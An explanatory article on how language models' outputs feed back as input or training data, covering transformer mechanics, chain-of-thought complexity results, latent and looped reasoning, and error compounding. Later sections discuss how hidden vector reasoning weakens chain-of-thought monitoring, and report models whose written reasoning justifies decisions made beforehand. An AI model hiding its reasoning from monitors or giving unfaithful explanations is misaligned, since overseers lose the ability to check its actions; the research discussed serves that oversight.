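# How a language model's outputs change its behaviour when they are fed back as input or training data

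## How a transformer reads its own output

A language model is a computer program that estimates how likely each possible continuation of a text is. Nearly all current models use a neural network design called the transformer. The model produces one token, which is a word or part of a word, adds it to the text, and reads the longer text before producing the next token. Researchers call this autoregressive generation. The model's context is the text it can read when it produces a token, including what it has already written.

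A language model's output can be fed back in two ways. In the context loop, the model reads its output as input, while its weights (the learned numbers that determine how it computes) stay fixed. In the retraining loop, developers use the output as training data, which changes the weights of the model or its successor. The context loop lets a model write out intermediate reasoning, called chain of thought, before it answers, but the model's mistakes also stay in the text it reads. The retraining loop can improve a skill, but it can also cause model collapse, in which a model first loses rare content and later declines in quality. Both loops depend on how a transformer computes the next token from a text.

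### One sentence through the network

*Transformer Explainer* (Cho, Kim and colleagues, 2024) uses the phrase "Data visualization empowers" to show how GPT-2 works. GPT-2, which OpenAI released in 2019, is tiny by current standards, but its architecture resembles that of later models. The software first splits the phrase into four tokens: "Data", "visualization", "em" and "powers". GPT-2 has a vocabulary of 50,257 tokens and stores a vector, a list of numbers, for each one. In GPT-2 Large the list has 1,280 entries, according to *Exploring Large Language Models (LLMs) through interactive Python activities* (2025). The network looks up the four vectors and adds information about each token's position in the sequence.

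The vectors then pass through a stack of layers, all built in the same way. Each layer begins with attention, which lets one position draw on others. At the position of "powers", the layer computes a query, and at every position it computes a key and a value. It compares the query with the keys of "Data", "visualization", "em" and "powers" itself, turns the similarities into proportions that add up to one, and sums the values in those proportions. A mask blocks later positions, so "Data" never receives anything from "powers". After attention comes a small network, the multilayer perceptron or MLP, which processes each position separately. The layer adds both results to the vector it started from. In the notation of *Do All Autoregressive Transformers Remember Facts the Same Way?* (2025), slightly simplified:

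h(ℓ, i) = h(ℓ−1, i) + a(ℓ, i) + m(ℓ, i)

Here h(ℓ, i) is the vector at position i after layer ℓ, and m is the MLP's contribution. The attention term a depends on the vectors from layer ℓ−1 at positions 1 to i.

After the last layer, the model converts the vector at the final position into one score for each of the 50,257 tokens. A function called softmax turns the scores into probabilities.

The software still has to pick a token. Greedy decoding always takes the most probable one, while sampling draws at random according to the probabilities. A setting called temperature adjusts how random the draw is. The software divides every score z by the temperature T before the softmax, so the probability of token i becomes exp(zᵢ/T) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ/T). Suppose three candidates have probabilities of 70%, 20% and 10% at a temperature of 1. They become 91%, 7% and 2% at a temperature of 0.5, and 52%, 28%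 and 20% at a temperature of 2. As the temperature approaches zero, sampling turns into greedy decoding. Many systems also discard the least likely candidates before drawing.

If the draw yields "users", the software appends it to the text, which now has five tokens. The vector for "users" then enters the network's first layer at the fifth position. The cycle repeats until the model produces a special end-of-text token or the text reaches a length limit.

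### What travels from one step to the next

When the model processes "users", it can use what it computed for "powers" only by certain routes. In *Pretraining Latent Information Feedback Transformers with Teacher Supervision*, Tirosh, Amos and Geva (2026) distinguish the route through attention from the route through the chosen token. Through attention, a result computed by one layer at one position is available to the next layer at that position and all later ones. Internal results therefore move up through the layers and forward through the text, but never back down to lower layers.

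If a 36-layer network works out a fact at layer 30 while processing "powers", only layers 31 to 36 can use that result at the position of "users". If any of layers 1 to 30 needs the fact there, the network has to work it out again earlier in the stack or do without it.

The token is the only thing that goes from the top of the network back to the bottom, where every layer can use it. It carries very little information. Tirosh and colleagues point out that a choice among 100,000 tokens conveys at most about 17 bits, and for GPT-2's smaller vocabulary the limit is just under 16. By contrast, GPT-2 Large computes that choice from a vector of 1,280 numbers. The other candidate tokens and their probabilities are not included in the next step's input.

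This restriction can cause models to fail at questions that require looking up one fact and then using it to find another. In a 2024 study by Biran and colleagues, cited by Tirosh and colleagues, models sometimes retrieved the first fact in too late a layer to complete the second step. Copying the late result into an earlier layer corrected up to 66% of these failures.

A standard transformer feeds only the token itself back in. Its upper layers can't also feed the lower layers at the same position, because each would have to wait for the other, as *Turbo Connection* (2026) explains. Feeding the lower layers at the next position instead avoids this problem, but the network then has to process tokens strictly one after another, which makes training on long texts slow. Tirosh and colleagues get around this with an experimental model that receives, alongside each token, the probabilities of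 the 1,024 most likely candidates for that position. During training, a second model supplies those probabilities in advance. At sizes from 135 million to one billion weights, the experimental model outperformed ordinary transformers trained on the same number of tokens, and it matched or beat those trained with the same amount of computation.

The key-value cache, often mentioned in descriptions of how models run, saves computation rather than adding a further memory. Because of the mask, a new token cannot change anything the network computed at earlier positions, so the software stores the old keys and values instead of computing them again. Qasim, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *The Residual Stream Is All You Need*, removed the cache from six models of up to 4 billion weights and recomputed everything at each step. Under greedy decoding, they got the same 30 tokens as with the cache.

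In practice, using the cache can change the text a model writes. In *The Illusion of Equivalence*, Chodavarapu and Xu (2026) ran three models of 2 to 7 billion weights on school mathematics problems, using 16-bit numbers. The models wrote different texts with and without the cache in every condition, even under greedy decoding. The two procedures add the same numbers in a different order, and the computer rounds after each addition, so the results differ slightly. When two tokens are nearly tied, this difference can change which one the model chooses. With 32-bit numbers, the models chose the same tokens either way. This finding is compatible with the proof by Qasim and colleagues, which assumes that the order of operations stays the same, and it adds no new route for information. It illustrates how the cycle magnifies small differences, since every later step reads the changed token.

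The weights do not change while the model reads its own output. Each internal vector depends only on the weights and on the tokens at its own and earlier positions. The text therefore determines the model's entire internal state, and running the same model on the same tokens produces the same vectors, apart from rounding differences.

### Telling its own tokens from other people's

The basic transformer design does not mark which tokens the model wrote and which it received. The word "users" has the same starting vector whether a person typed it or the model produced it. Any difference in how the model processes the two must come from the surrounding text, which contains two kinds of clue.

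Chat software puts a role marker before each message to show whether it comes from the user, the assistant (the model's own role) or the system (the operator's instructions). In *Where Is the "Self" of a Large Language Model?*, Li, Li and colleagues (2026) tested the marker's effect by placing the same message under each of the three roles in 25 openly available models. In 13 of them, the internal vectors for the assistant version were clearly separate from those for the other two. Only seven could also answer correctly when asked who had written the message. One of these, Qwen3.8-27B, answered "you" with a probability of 0.77 for messages marked as the assistant's and at most 0.07 for messages under the other two roles.

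Li and colleagues then edited the internal vectors directly. In six of the seven models that had passed, they replaced the part that marked a message as the assistant's with the values the same text had as a user message. The models almost entirely stopped attributing the message to themselves, and they still answered arithmetic questions correctly. The reverse edit made them attribute user messages to themselves, though the strength of the effect varied a great deal between models. Because the messages did not have to come from the model, the test concerns the label and not true authorship, and a model that relies on the label will accept text falsely marked as its own.

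Models may also learn the labels less thoroughly than good test scores suggest. *The Illusion of Role Separation* (2025) found that models trained to follow the system message and treat the user's text as data had partly learned the shortcut of obeying whatever was closest to the beginning of the input. Placing a harmless general sentence before the key instruction severely weakened the separation between system and user text.

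The other clue is the probability the model assigns to the text. A model samples its own tokens from its own predictions, so on average it assigns them high probability. In *From Simulation to Enaction*, G. and Lindsey (2026) measured the entropy of models' predictions, which is near zero when a model puts almost all its probability on a single token. For Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct, the median was 0.02 on its own chat replies and 1.74 on ordinary web pages. Chat replies and web pages differ in many ways, so for a more informative test they had five models read their own and each other's answers to the same 20 prompts. Every model had its lowest entropy on its own answers. The gap was close to zero in models of about 2 billion weights and clearest at around 70 billion.

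This gap appears to come from post-training, the stage in which developers turn a raw text predictor into an assistant. G. and Lindsey did not find it in the raw version of Llama. In OLMo-3, whose developers published versions from several stages of training, it first appeared after training on example answers, and only when the text had the assistant label. After a later stage, which trained the model to favour preferred answers over rejected ones, it also appeared with unlabelled text.

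They also found an internal signal that tracks how unlikely the latest token was, and increasing it made the next prediction less certain. This creates a small feedback effect. When the raw Llama model wrote at low temperature, it kept reading unsurprising tokens, and its predictions grew more certain as the text went on. At a temperature of 1, its certainty stayed about level.

Low surprise cannot fully explain how a model answers questions about authorship. In *The Assistant as a Privileged Persona*, G. (2026) showed Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct one-sentence summaries and asked whether it had written them. The probability it gave to having written a summary was 0.85 to 0.88 for its own and near zero for human-written ones. It also did not identify famous passages such as the Declaration of Independence as its own, although it can predict them almost word for word. But it identified summaries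 by its raw version as its own about as readily as those it had written, so even in this favourable case it seems to detect a style more than an author.

A model can also draw on what it computed before a word appeared. *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (2026) reports an experiment in which researchers forced a random word into a reply by Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.1, then asked the model whether the word was intentional. The model usually called it an accident. When the researchers also inserted an internal pattern for that word at positions before it, the model more often called the word intentional. Inserting the pattern after the word had no similar effect. The visible tokens were the same in each case, so the answer must have depended partly on earlier internal results, which reached the later positions through attention.

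Language models do not reliably recognise their own writing. In *Know Thyself?* (2025), most models scored below 90% accuracy when judging whether a text was their own. When identifying which of ten models had written a text, they did little better than the 10% expected from guessing.

### Training on given text and on the model's own text

During most of its training a model does not read its own output at all. It reads text that already exists, and it learns by a method called teacher forcing, which Lamb, Goyal and colleagues (2016), in *Professor Forcing*, trace to work by Williams and Zipser in 1989. The method treats the probability of a whole text as a product of steps, each one the probability of a token given all the true tokens before it. Training raises these probabilities by minimising

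−Σₜ log p(true token t | true tokens before t)

Suppose the training text is "Data visualization empowers users". After "Data", an untrained model might give "visualization" a probability of 0.1% and "base" a higher one. Training adjusts the weights to make "visualization" more likely. At the next position, the model receives "visualization" from the training text, whatever it predicted. Because all the inputs are known in advance, the network can process every position of a long text at the same time, which is a large part of why transformers are practical to train.

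Teacher forcing also keeps the training targets consistent with the model's input. *Transformers with RL or SFT Provably Learn Sparse Boolean Functions, But Differently* (2025) analyses a task in which a model multiplies a series of +1s and −1s and writes down each running product. If the correct product so far is +1 but the model has written −1, and the next factor is +1, the right continuation from what the model wrote is −1, while the training target is +1. A model trained on these targets while reading its own early mistakes would often learn the opposite of the rule, so the later steps become hard to learn until the earlier ones are reliable.

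During training, a language model predicts each token from the true earlier tokens, but in use it continues from tokens it generated itself. *Distill Where the Student Goes* (2026) calls this mismatch exposure bias.

Reinforcement learning removes that mismatch because the model trains on text it has written itself. At each step it continues from the prompt and its own earlier tokens, as it does in use. *Supervised Fine-Tuning versus Reinforcement Learning* (Jiang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) compares the two approaches. Supervised fine-tuning takes pairs of a prompt x and a given response y and raises the probability of y. In reinforcement learning, the model receives only x and samples y from its own probabilities. A reward function then scores y, and training changes the weights to raise the average score. Because there is no correct next token to copy, only a score for the response, training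 makes the model more likely to repeat whatever it happened to write in responses that scored well.

Suppose a model writes many responses, a checker accepts some of them, and developers fine-tune the model on the accepted ones. *Iterative Deployment Improves Planning Skills in LLMs* (2025) shows that one step of this training is equivalent, except for the size of the step, to a step of reinforcement learning with a reward of 1 for accepted responses and 0 for rejected ones. This holds when the responses come from the current model. If they come from an earlier version, the equivalence requires a correction term.

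### The two loops

The context loop has a simple formal description. Geng, Mohamed and colleagues (2026), in *Markovian Generation Chains in Large Language Models*, study what happens when a model rephrases a sentence, then rephrases the result, and so on. They fix the model, the prompt and the decoding settings. Each new text s then comes from the same rule P, applied to the last text alone:

s(t+1) ~ P( · | s(t))

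The symbol ~ means "drawn from". Each step is a separate call to the model, with no memory of earlier steps. In one example with greedy decoding, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct changed "begin" to "start" in a sentence about a prologue, then changed it back, and kept alternating between the two words.

The same description works for single tokens. In *Large Language Models as Markov Chains*, Zekri, Odonnat and colleagues (2024) treat the entire context as the state of the system. Each step adds a token and, once the context is full, drops the oldest one. They built a toy model with two possible tokens and a context of up to three tokens, which allows only 14 possible contexts. They then calculated how long the starting text continues to affect the output. Its influence was gone after about 30 steps at a temperature of 2 and about 300 at a temperature of 1, but persisted after a million at 0.2. Real models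 have far too many possible contexts for this calculation. In a conversation, the user also adds new text at every turn, so the next text depends on more than the last one.

In the retraining loop, what changes from step to step is the set of weights, θ. One round consists of drawing a dataset D from the current model and training on it:

D(k) ~ p( · | θ(k)), then θ(k+1) = A(D(k))

A stands for the whole training procedure. It may start from the old weights or from scratch, and it may keep only the outputs that pass a check or mix in text written by people.

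| | Context loop | Retraining loop |
|---|---|---|
| What stays fixed | The weights | The training procedure, if developers keep it the same |
| What each step carries forward | The text, word for word | Whatever training extracted from a sample of texts |
| Where a deviation sits | In the tokens of one context | In the weights |
| What resets it | Removing the text, or starting afresh | Restoring the old weights, or training on other data |

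Suppose a model writes that a treaty dates from 1848 when the right year is 1846. In the context loop, the wrong year stays in the conversation, and the model reads it each time it writes another token. A new conversation uses the same unchanged model and does not contain the error, unless the text comes back by another path. Li and colleagues note that models now work as agents that read and write their own records, and a wrong year in such a record will enter the next context too.

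If developers train on that conversation, the effect is harder to predict. A single wrong date among millions of documents may change nothing noticeable. If many of the model's outputs repeat the error, the next model becomes more likely to give the wrong year to anyone who asks, even in a new conversation. Omissions also carry over. If the old model could have stated a fact but none of the sampled texts include it, the new training data will lack that fact unless another source supplies it.

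Reinforcement learning feeds a model's output back as input while it writes each response, then as training data afterwards. The weights stay fixed during writing, so a deviation exists only in the tokens. Training then uses the reward to update the weights. If a response with an unusual phrase scores well, that phrase becomes a little more probable in later responses, whether or not it affected the score.

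## What feeding text back adds to computation

One pass through a 36-layer transformer allows a chain of about 36 steps, each depending on the result of the one before. A longer prompt gives the network more positions to process in parallel through the same 36 layers, so it does not lengthen the chain.

Writing a token lengthens the chain of calculations a model can carry out, because the token goes back into the network's first layer. A model that writes 100 tokens before it answers can carry out a chain about 100 times as long as if it answered immediately, provided it can put each intermediate result into the tokens it writes.

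### Eight swaps by hand

Suppose five objects are lined up in the order A B C D E. Each instruction names two positions, and the objects in those positions swap.

| Instruction | Positions to swap | Order afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 and 3 | C B A D E |
| 2 | 2 and 5 | C E A D B |
| 3 | 3 and 4 | C E D A B |
| 4 | 1 and 2 | E C D A B |
| 5 | 4 and 5 | E C D B A |
| 6 | 2 and 4 | E B D C A |
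| 7 | 1 and 5 | A B D C E |
| 8 | 3 and 4 | A B C D E |

The last swap happens to restore the starting order. A model that writes the right-hand column as it goes does little work at each step. To write the sixth order, for example, it looks up the fifth, finds the sixth instruction and exchanges two letters. The work per step would be almost the same with 8,000 instructions instead of eight.

Without the written orders, the network has to get from the instructions to the answer in one pass. It can combine neighbouring swaps before it knows which objects they will move, so it does not have to apply them one at a time. Swaps 1 to 4 together fill positions 1 to 5 with the objects from positions 5, 3, 4, 1 and 2, in that order. Swaps 5 to 8 together fill them from positions 4, 5, 2, 3 and 1. Replacing each number in the second list with the entry at that position in the first list gives 1, 2,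 3, 4, 5, so every object ends where it began.

The network could work out the two halves at the same time, building each from its own two halves. Eight swaps then take three levels of combining, 1,000 swaps take ten, and a million take twenty. The number of levels still grows with the number of swaps, though slowly, while the network's number of layers is fixed.

Li, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Chain of Thought Empowers Transformers to Solve Inherently Serial Problems*, trained transformers on a version of this task that used arbitrary rearrangements of five objects instead of swaps. Models that had to answer directly were mostly around 20% accurate, the rate expected from guessing among five options. Models that wrote down the result after each rearrangement performed well. The researchers counted a chain as correct only if the model predicted every token correctly when given the correct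 earlier tokens. Under greedy decoding, this is equivalent to writing the whole chain correctly.

Training on written steps also gives a model more information about the task, which alone might have explained the gain. Li and colleagues therefore trained other models to predict the same intermediate results without receiving them as input. These models did not solve the task well either, so learning to predict the intermediate results was not enough without reading them back.

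Writing out steps helped less when the task was to add a series of numbers and keep the remainder after dividing by 7, because a network can total all the numbers in parallel. Shallow networks solved this task for series of moderate length without reading back their partial sums, but written steps still helped a great deal with long series.

### What one pass can compute

Theorists use circuits to describe the limits of what a model can compute in a single pass. A Boolean circuit is a network of gates, each of which turns some ones and zeros into a single one or zero. Its depth is the number of gates on the longest path from input to output. The class TC⁰ contains the problems that circuits of a fixed depth can solve, however long the input. The number of gates may grow with the input length n, but no faster than a polynomial such as n² or n³. The gates compute AND, OR, NOT and MAJORITY,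 which outputs a one when at least half of its inputs are ones. Every gate except NOT can take any number of inputs. Such circuits can multiply long numbers and add up long lists of them.

*The Expressive Power of Transformers with Chain of Thought* (Merrill and Sabharwal, 2023) starts from the pair's earlier proof that a transformer answering in one pass can solve only problems in TC⁰. The proof allows the bits in each internal number to grow with the logarithm of the input length, just enough to represent positions and add across them. With this precision, a fixed number of layers corresponds to a fixed circuit depth.

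Deciding whether a series of swaps restores the starting order is probably outside TC⁰. It is among the hardest problems in NC¹, a class whose circuits have gates with at most two inputs and a depth that grows with the logarithm of the input length. If TC⁰ and NC¹ differ, as most complexity theorists believe, no single transformer can solve it in one pass at every length.

The theorem concerns sequences of swaps of every length. If each layer performed one level of combining, 36 layers could handle 2³⁶ swaps, about 69 billion, which is far more than any current model can take as input. The theorem therefore does not explain why a large model might fail on a few dozen swaps. The model may not have learned the combining method in training.

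Li and colleagues prove a stricter limit under the more realistic assumption that the model uses a fixed number of bits and rounds after every addition, as computers do. One pass can then compute only functions in AC⁰, which is TC⁰ without the MAJORITY gate. AC⁰ circuits cannot determine whether a long string contains an odd or an even number of ones.

### What written steps add

With written steps, the power of a transformer depends on how many it can take. Merrill and Sabharwal write CoT(t(n)) for the problems that some transformer can solve by writing t(n) tokens after an input of length n, and they prove three bounds:

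TIME(t(n)) ⊆ CoT(t(n))

CoT(t(n)) ⊆ SPACE(t(n) + log n)

CoT(t(n)) ⊆ T̃IME(t(n)² + n²)

TIME and SPACE refer to a Turing machine, the standard mathematical model of a computer, which follows a fixed program and reads and writes symbols on a tape. TIME limits how many steps the machine takes, and SPACE limits how much tape it uses. The tilde means the bound ignores logarithmic factors.

The first line means that a transformer can simulate a Turing machine by writing one token per step. Each token records what the machine changed on its tape and which way it moved. When the machine returns to a place on the tape, the transformer uses attention to find the last token that recorded a change there. The third line means that a Turing machine can simulate the transformer in roughly the square of the time. Writing out steps therefore extends what a transformer can compute, but only to things an ordinary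 computer can also compute.

Chains whose length grows only logarithmically with the input add little or nothing. For an input of 1,000 tokens, such a chain has about ten steps. Merrill and Sabharwal show that a transformer with so few steps stays within L, the class of problems a machine can solve with memory that grows only logarithmically, and they know of no concrete problem where the steps would help. Li and colleagues show a stronger limit in their setting, where these steps leave the model within the same circuit class as before. This is because a circuit can check every possible chain in parallel and keep the one in which every token is what the transformer would have written. If each of the ten tokens is a 0 or a 1, there are only 1,024 chains to check.

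The gain appears when the number of steps grows in proportion to the input's length. Linear steps are enough to recognise every regular language, meaning any pattern that a machine with a fixed number of states can detect. The swap tracker is such a machine, with one state for each of the 120 possible orders of its five objects. At each step, the transformer reads the last state it wrote, uses attention to find the next instruction, and looks up the new state in its MLP. With linear steps, a transformer can recognise at most the context-sensitive languages, a much larger class that covers everything a machine can recognise with a tape about as long as its input.

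With a polynomial number of steps, transformers can solve exactly the problems in P, the class that ordinary computers can solve in polynomial time. For example, about n² steps are enough to determine whether a route exists between two points in a network of one-way streets. Merrill and Sabharwal point out that running a large model for a polynomial number of passes may take too much computation in practice.

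The positive results depend on an idealised transformer that divides its attention equally among the positions it selects and gives the others none. Unlike standard models, it also normalises selected parts of a vector separately. The proof for Turing machines also uses a mask that hides the current position as well as later ones. The upper limits hold without these features.

Li and colleagues use a different construction, in which T written steps reproduce any circuit with T gates. Each token is the output of one gate. The position information added at the input specifies which two earlier values the network fetches next and which gate it applies to them. Each value re-enters the network as a token, so the circuit can be far deeper than the transformer. But the position information includes the circuit's wiring, so this proof allows a different network for each input length, whereas Merrill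 and Sabharwal's construction uses one network for all lengths.

In both proofs the written tokens have to carry intermediate results, so extra length alone would not help. This agrees with a 2022 experiment by Wei and colleagues, which Li and colleagues cite. Models that first wrote a row of dots as long as the working would have been did no better than models that answered directly.

### Feeding back vectors instead of tokens

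A token carries only a small part of the information in the vector that produced it. In *Training Large Language Models to Reason in a Continuous Latent Space*, Hao, Sukhbaatar and colleagues (2024) introduced Coconut, a method that trains a model to take the network's final vector directly as its next input at some steps, without writing a word at those steps. One vector can represent several possible next steps, so the model can explore them together instead of committing to one. Coconut outperformed written reasoning on some logic tasks that require a lot of search.

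These hidden steps are harder to train because no text shows what each vector should be. One solution is CODI, a method that *Dynamics Within Latent Chain-of-Thought* (2026) compares with Coconut. CODI trains a model to give the correct answer and to match, at certain points, the internal vectors of a teacher model that writes out its steps.

Looped transformers feed vectors back in another way, by sending them through the same layers several times before choosing a token. Geiping and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling up Test-Time Compute with Latent Reasoning*, built Huginn, a looped model with 3.5 billion weights and a repeated block of four layers. It needed no examples of written reasoning, and they call it a proof of concept. Le, Doan and colleagues (2026), in *Looped Transformers*, collected figures for its accuracy on HellaSwag, a test of choosing sensible endings to short passages. Accuracy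 rose from 58.5% with 8 loops to 64.7% with 16, but only to 65.2% with 32. Speed fell from 726 tokens a second to 380 and then 201.

Loops add no text, but they can use extra memory. According to *LoopCoder-v2* (2026), standard software stores separate keys and values for each loop, so a model that runs its block ten times needs ten times the memory for that block's keys and values.

Looping a network a fixed number of times makes it deeper, but the total depth is still fixed, so the theoretical limit remains. To track swaps at every length, the network would need more loops as the input grows. The number could grow slowly, since combining 1,000 swaps takes only ten levels. Saunshi and colleagues proved in 2025 that m loops can reproduce m written steps. Le and colleagues point out that the construction also adds m token positions, wider vectors and more attention heads, so looping alone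 does not provide this ability.

Trained models give similarly mixed results. Saunshi and colleagues trained a 12-layer block that ran twice and an ordinary 24-layer network, each on 250 billion tokens. The looped model scored higher on mathematical word problems, at 34.3 against 29.3, but was worse at predicting text, with a perplexity of 7.90 against 7.40. Perplexity measures how uncertain a model is about the next token, so lower is better. When the looped model had 8, 6 or 4 distinct layers, repeated to a depth of 24, its mathematics score differed from the ordinary network's by −0.9, +0.5 and −4.5 points respectively. Reusing layers can improve reasoning for a given number of weights, but too few distinct layers make it worse.

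Better training has since made the loops more useful. In a 2026 experiment described in a survey by Le and colleagues, a method called RLTT used the reward for a finished answer to train the predictions at every loop, whereas the usual method trains only those at the last loop. This raised the accuracy of a looped model with 2.6 billion weights on MATH-500, a set of competition problems, from 71.6% to 86.0%. The model could still write up to 2,048 tokens, so the loops supplemented its written reasoning. In another 2026 study in the same survey, running extra loops at the time of use let a model solve some problems that needed longer chains of reasoning than any in its training.

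Other designs carry vectors from one token to the next. *Latent Lattice Language Models* (Duggal, Wu and colleagues, 2026) gives each layer a second set of vectors that persists as the text grows. At 406 million weights, this model had a perplexity of 14.40, compared with 15.41 for an ordinary transformer of the same size. *Recurrent Looped Transformer* (Zhang, 2026) passes the decoder's final vector to the next position, so a path across t tokens runs through t times as many layers as a single pass. Zhang had not yet established whether this improves reasoning.

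A leading commercial model, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, also appears to use looped layers, as *The Information* reported in September 2026. *What's neuralese and why is everyone so concerned about it?* (Hashim, 2026) quotes the reply of OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, that the depth of Astra's computation was "within a factor of two of GPT-4". If so, Astra still has to write down much of a long calculation. *Why are AI safety experts alarmed by reports OpenAI's Astra model uses "recurrent depth"?* (Kahn, 2026) reports that OpenAI researchers said they had limited the looping to keep the model's reasoning legible.

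The most obvious loss when vectors replace tokens is that people can no longer read the steps. Anyone can check the order "E C D A B" in the swap example, and a program can compare every written order with the instructions. Neither can check a vector of a thousand numbers this way without further research into what it represents. Developers read chains of thought to catch unauthorised actions, so hidden steps weaken a safety measure already in use. eWeek's *GPT-6 Astra* reports that OpenAI found Astra's reasoning substantially harder to monitor than that of its predecessor, GPT-5.6, though looping may not be the reason.

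Ordinary model improvements have a similar effect. In *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?*, Pachocki and a team at OpenAI (2026) found that models with lower perplexity after their initial training reason better without written steps. Some architecture changes also helped. In *Hillclimbing perplexity is bad for chain-of-thought monitorability*, draganover (2026) collected further evidence of a strong correlation between lower perplexity and better reasoning without written steps. A standard transformer can therefore come to need less writing for the same problem, even without a new feedback path.

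The other loss is a form of error control. Choosing a token works like rounding. If the network's internal vector for the fourth order is slightly off but still clearly favours "E C D A B", the model writes exactly that, without the deviation. When the vector itself is fed back, the deviation is carried along and may grow from step to step. Designers add parts to prevent this. *Thinking Deeper, Not Longer* (2026) describes a looped network with a gate biased towards leaving the vector mostly unchanged at each pass. But rounding to a wrong token discards the alternatives, while a vector could have represented both the right order and the wrong one.

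### Whether the written steps do the work

The theorems show that suitable weights exist, but not that training will find them, as Merrill and Sabharwal say of their own constructions. Li and colleagues trained models that did learn to use written steps, but from chains the researchers had designed for each task. Later theoretical work studies learning directly. *From Sparse Dependence to Sparse Attention* (2024) argues that chain of thought reduces the number of examples a transformer needs, and *Transformers Provably Learn Chain-of-Thought Reasoning with Length Generalization* (2025) proves that transformers can learn such reasoning in a way that extends to longer problems.

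It is hard to measure how much written reasoning helps a large language model. The obvious test compares answers given after written reasoning with answers given directly, but many models reason in writing even when asked only for the answer. *Spontaneous reasoning reorders language models' gains from chain-of-thought* (2026) tested 29 openly available models on three reasoning benchmarks. In one condition the researchers asked for the answer alone, and in another they prevented any reasoning by writing the opening of the answer themselves. The models differed widely in how often they reasoned unasked, and this changed which of them appeared to gain most from chain of thought. A model can seem to gain little because it was already reasoning when asked for the answer alone.

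Other experiments test when a model settles on its answer. In *Beyond the Commitment Boundary*, Scalena, Candussio and colleagues (2026) estimated the answer a model would give after each step of its reasoning. The estimates typically changed from passing guesses to one stable answer, often in a single step and well before the reasoning ended. Stopping there shortened the reasoning by up to 55% with negligible loss of accuracy. The later steps contributed almost nothing to the answer, though the earlier ones may have produced it. *Large Language Models Decide Early and Explain Later* (2026) tracks the predicted answer in a similar way and reaches the conclusion in its title.

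Some decisions come earlier still. In *Therefore I am. I Think*, Esakkiraja, Akhiyarov and colleagues (2026) studied models deciding whether to use an external tool. A simple classifier could often read the decision from the internal vectors before the model wrote anything, and in some cases before its first reasoning token. When the researchers altered the vectors to push for the opposite decision, the behaviour changed in 7% to 79% of cases, depending on the model and the test. The written reasoning often justified the new choice.

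These findings are compatible with the theorems because the tasks differ. A model can probably decide in one pass whether to use a tool, so it can make the decision before writing an explanation. To solve a problem that needs more dependent steps than one pass allows, the model has to work through some of them in the text. Whether a model's written reasoning determines its answer can therefore depend on the question.

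A more direct test is to change the written steps and see whether the answer changes. In the swap example, suppose a researcher replaces the fourth order, E C D A B, with E C D B A. A model that continues from the altered line will finish with B A C D E instead of A B C D E. The answer will stay the same if the model works from the original instructions, or if it notices the error and corrects it, as reasoning models sometimes do.

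The result also depends on where the researcher makes the change. *The Last Word Often Wins* (2026) proposes that a model reading a finished chain mostly follows any explicit statement of the answer. If the text ends with "the final order is A B C D E", the model may copy that line regardless of the fourth order. The test would then suggest that the fourth order was irrelevant, even if the model had relied on it when writing the chain. Removing the closing statement, or making the change while the model is still writing, avoids this mistake.

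## Whether errors must build up in long outputs

Writing out a long chain of steps lets a model do more computation, but also gives it more chances to make a mistake that it will then read as input. Whether mistakes build up depends on how accurate the model's probabilities are and on what it does after a mistake, since feeding tokens back does not cause deviation by itself.

Suppose a source of two-word texts starts with "tea" 60% of the time and follows "tea" with "milk" 70% of the time. A model with exactly these probabilities writes "tea milk" in 0.6 × 0.7 = 42% of its texts, just as the source does. The model reads its own "tea" before choosing "milk", but this makes no difference, because the right probabilities after "tea" are the same whoever wrote it. The same reasoning works for texts of any length, since the probability of a text is always a product of this kind. The match requires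 sampling at a temperature of 1, whereas greedy decoding would write "tea milk" every time.

Real models get these probabilities slightly wrong. A quantity called the KL divergence measures the total error. For each text from the source, it takes the probability under the source, divides it by the probability under the model, and averages the logarithm of the result. Both probabilities are products, and the logarithm of a product is a sum, so the total splits into one term per token:

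KL(p ‖ q) = Σₜ E[ KL( p( · | x₁…xₜ₋₁) ‖ q( · | x₁…xₜ₋₁) ) ]

Here p is the source, q is the model, and E is the average over beginnings x₁…xₜ₋₁ drawn from the source. This is the chain rule for KL divergence. Teacher forcing minimises the same sum, apart from a constant that depends only on the source. If the terms average 0.001, the total is 0.1 after 100 tokens and 1 after 1,000, so the error on beginnings drawn from the source grows in proportion to length.

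The total also limits how much the model's behaviour can differ from the source's. Pinsker's inequality, a standard result, shows that the probabilities they give to any outcome can't differ by more than √(KL/2), where KL is the total. That is 22 percentage points for a total of 0.1 and 71 for a total of 1. Once the total reaches 2, the limit is 100 points, which is no restriction because two probabilities can never differ by more than that.

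The formula leaves out beginnings that only the model would write. Suppose the model gives a 0.1% probability to a first word that the source never uses, which adds about 0.001 to the total. No text from the source starts with that word, so the total would be the same whether the model then returned to sensible text or wrote nonsense for the next 1,000 tokens.

### The exponential argument

In 2023 Yann LeCun, then chief AI scientist at Meta, argued that such departures make long outputs unreliable. In slides for a talk at Harvard, LeCun (2024) pictured all possible token sequences as a tree, with the correct answers forming a smaller tree inside it. If each token has a probability e of leaving the smaller tree, an answer of n tokens is correct with probability

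P(correct) = (1 − e)ⁿ

The slides call the problem "not fixable (without a major redesign)". LeCun repeated the claim that "Auto-Regressive LLMs are doomed" at New York University in September 2025, according to PPC Land's *LeCun calls auto regressive LLMs doomed at NYU seminar*.

The algebra is correct, so the dispute is about the argument's assumptions. Miranda (2026), in *Autoregressive Models + LLMs Exponential Error-Compounding Argument*, lists three: the error rate is the same at every position, errors at different positions are independent, and the model never recovers from an error. LeCun called independence a strong assumption in a 2024 interview, as Sawtell-Rickson recounts in *Autoregressive Errors are Independent?* (2025).

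If the assumptions hold, the formula also gives the longest task a model can complete at a chosen success rate s. Writing p for the accuracy of each step, 1 − e, and solving pⁿ = s gives

n = ln(s) / ln(p)

| Accuracy per step | Steps at 50% success | Steps at 80% success | Steps at 99% success |
|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | 69 | 22 | 1 |
| 99.9% | 693 | 223 | 10 |
| 99.99% | 6,931 | 2,231 | 100 |

Reducing the error rate e to a tenth lets a model complete tasks about ten times as long with the same chance of success. The length of tasks models can complete can therefore grow quickly even if success decays exponentially with length, as long as e keeps falling. For any fixed e above zero, though, the chance of success still approaches zero as outputs get longer.

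### Learning only from correct examples

The same worry arose earlier in robotics, where programs learn to act by copying an expert. A program that copies a driver who never leaves the lane has no examples of steering back into it. Stéphane Ross and Drew Bagnell proved in 2010 that, in the worst case, such a program's mistakes grow with the square of the task's length.

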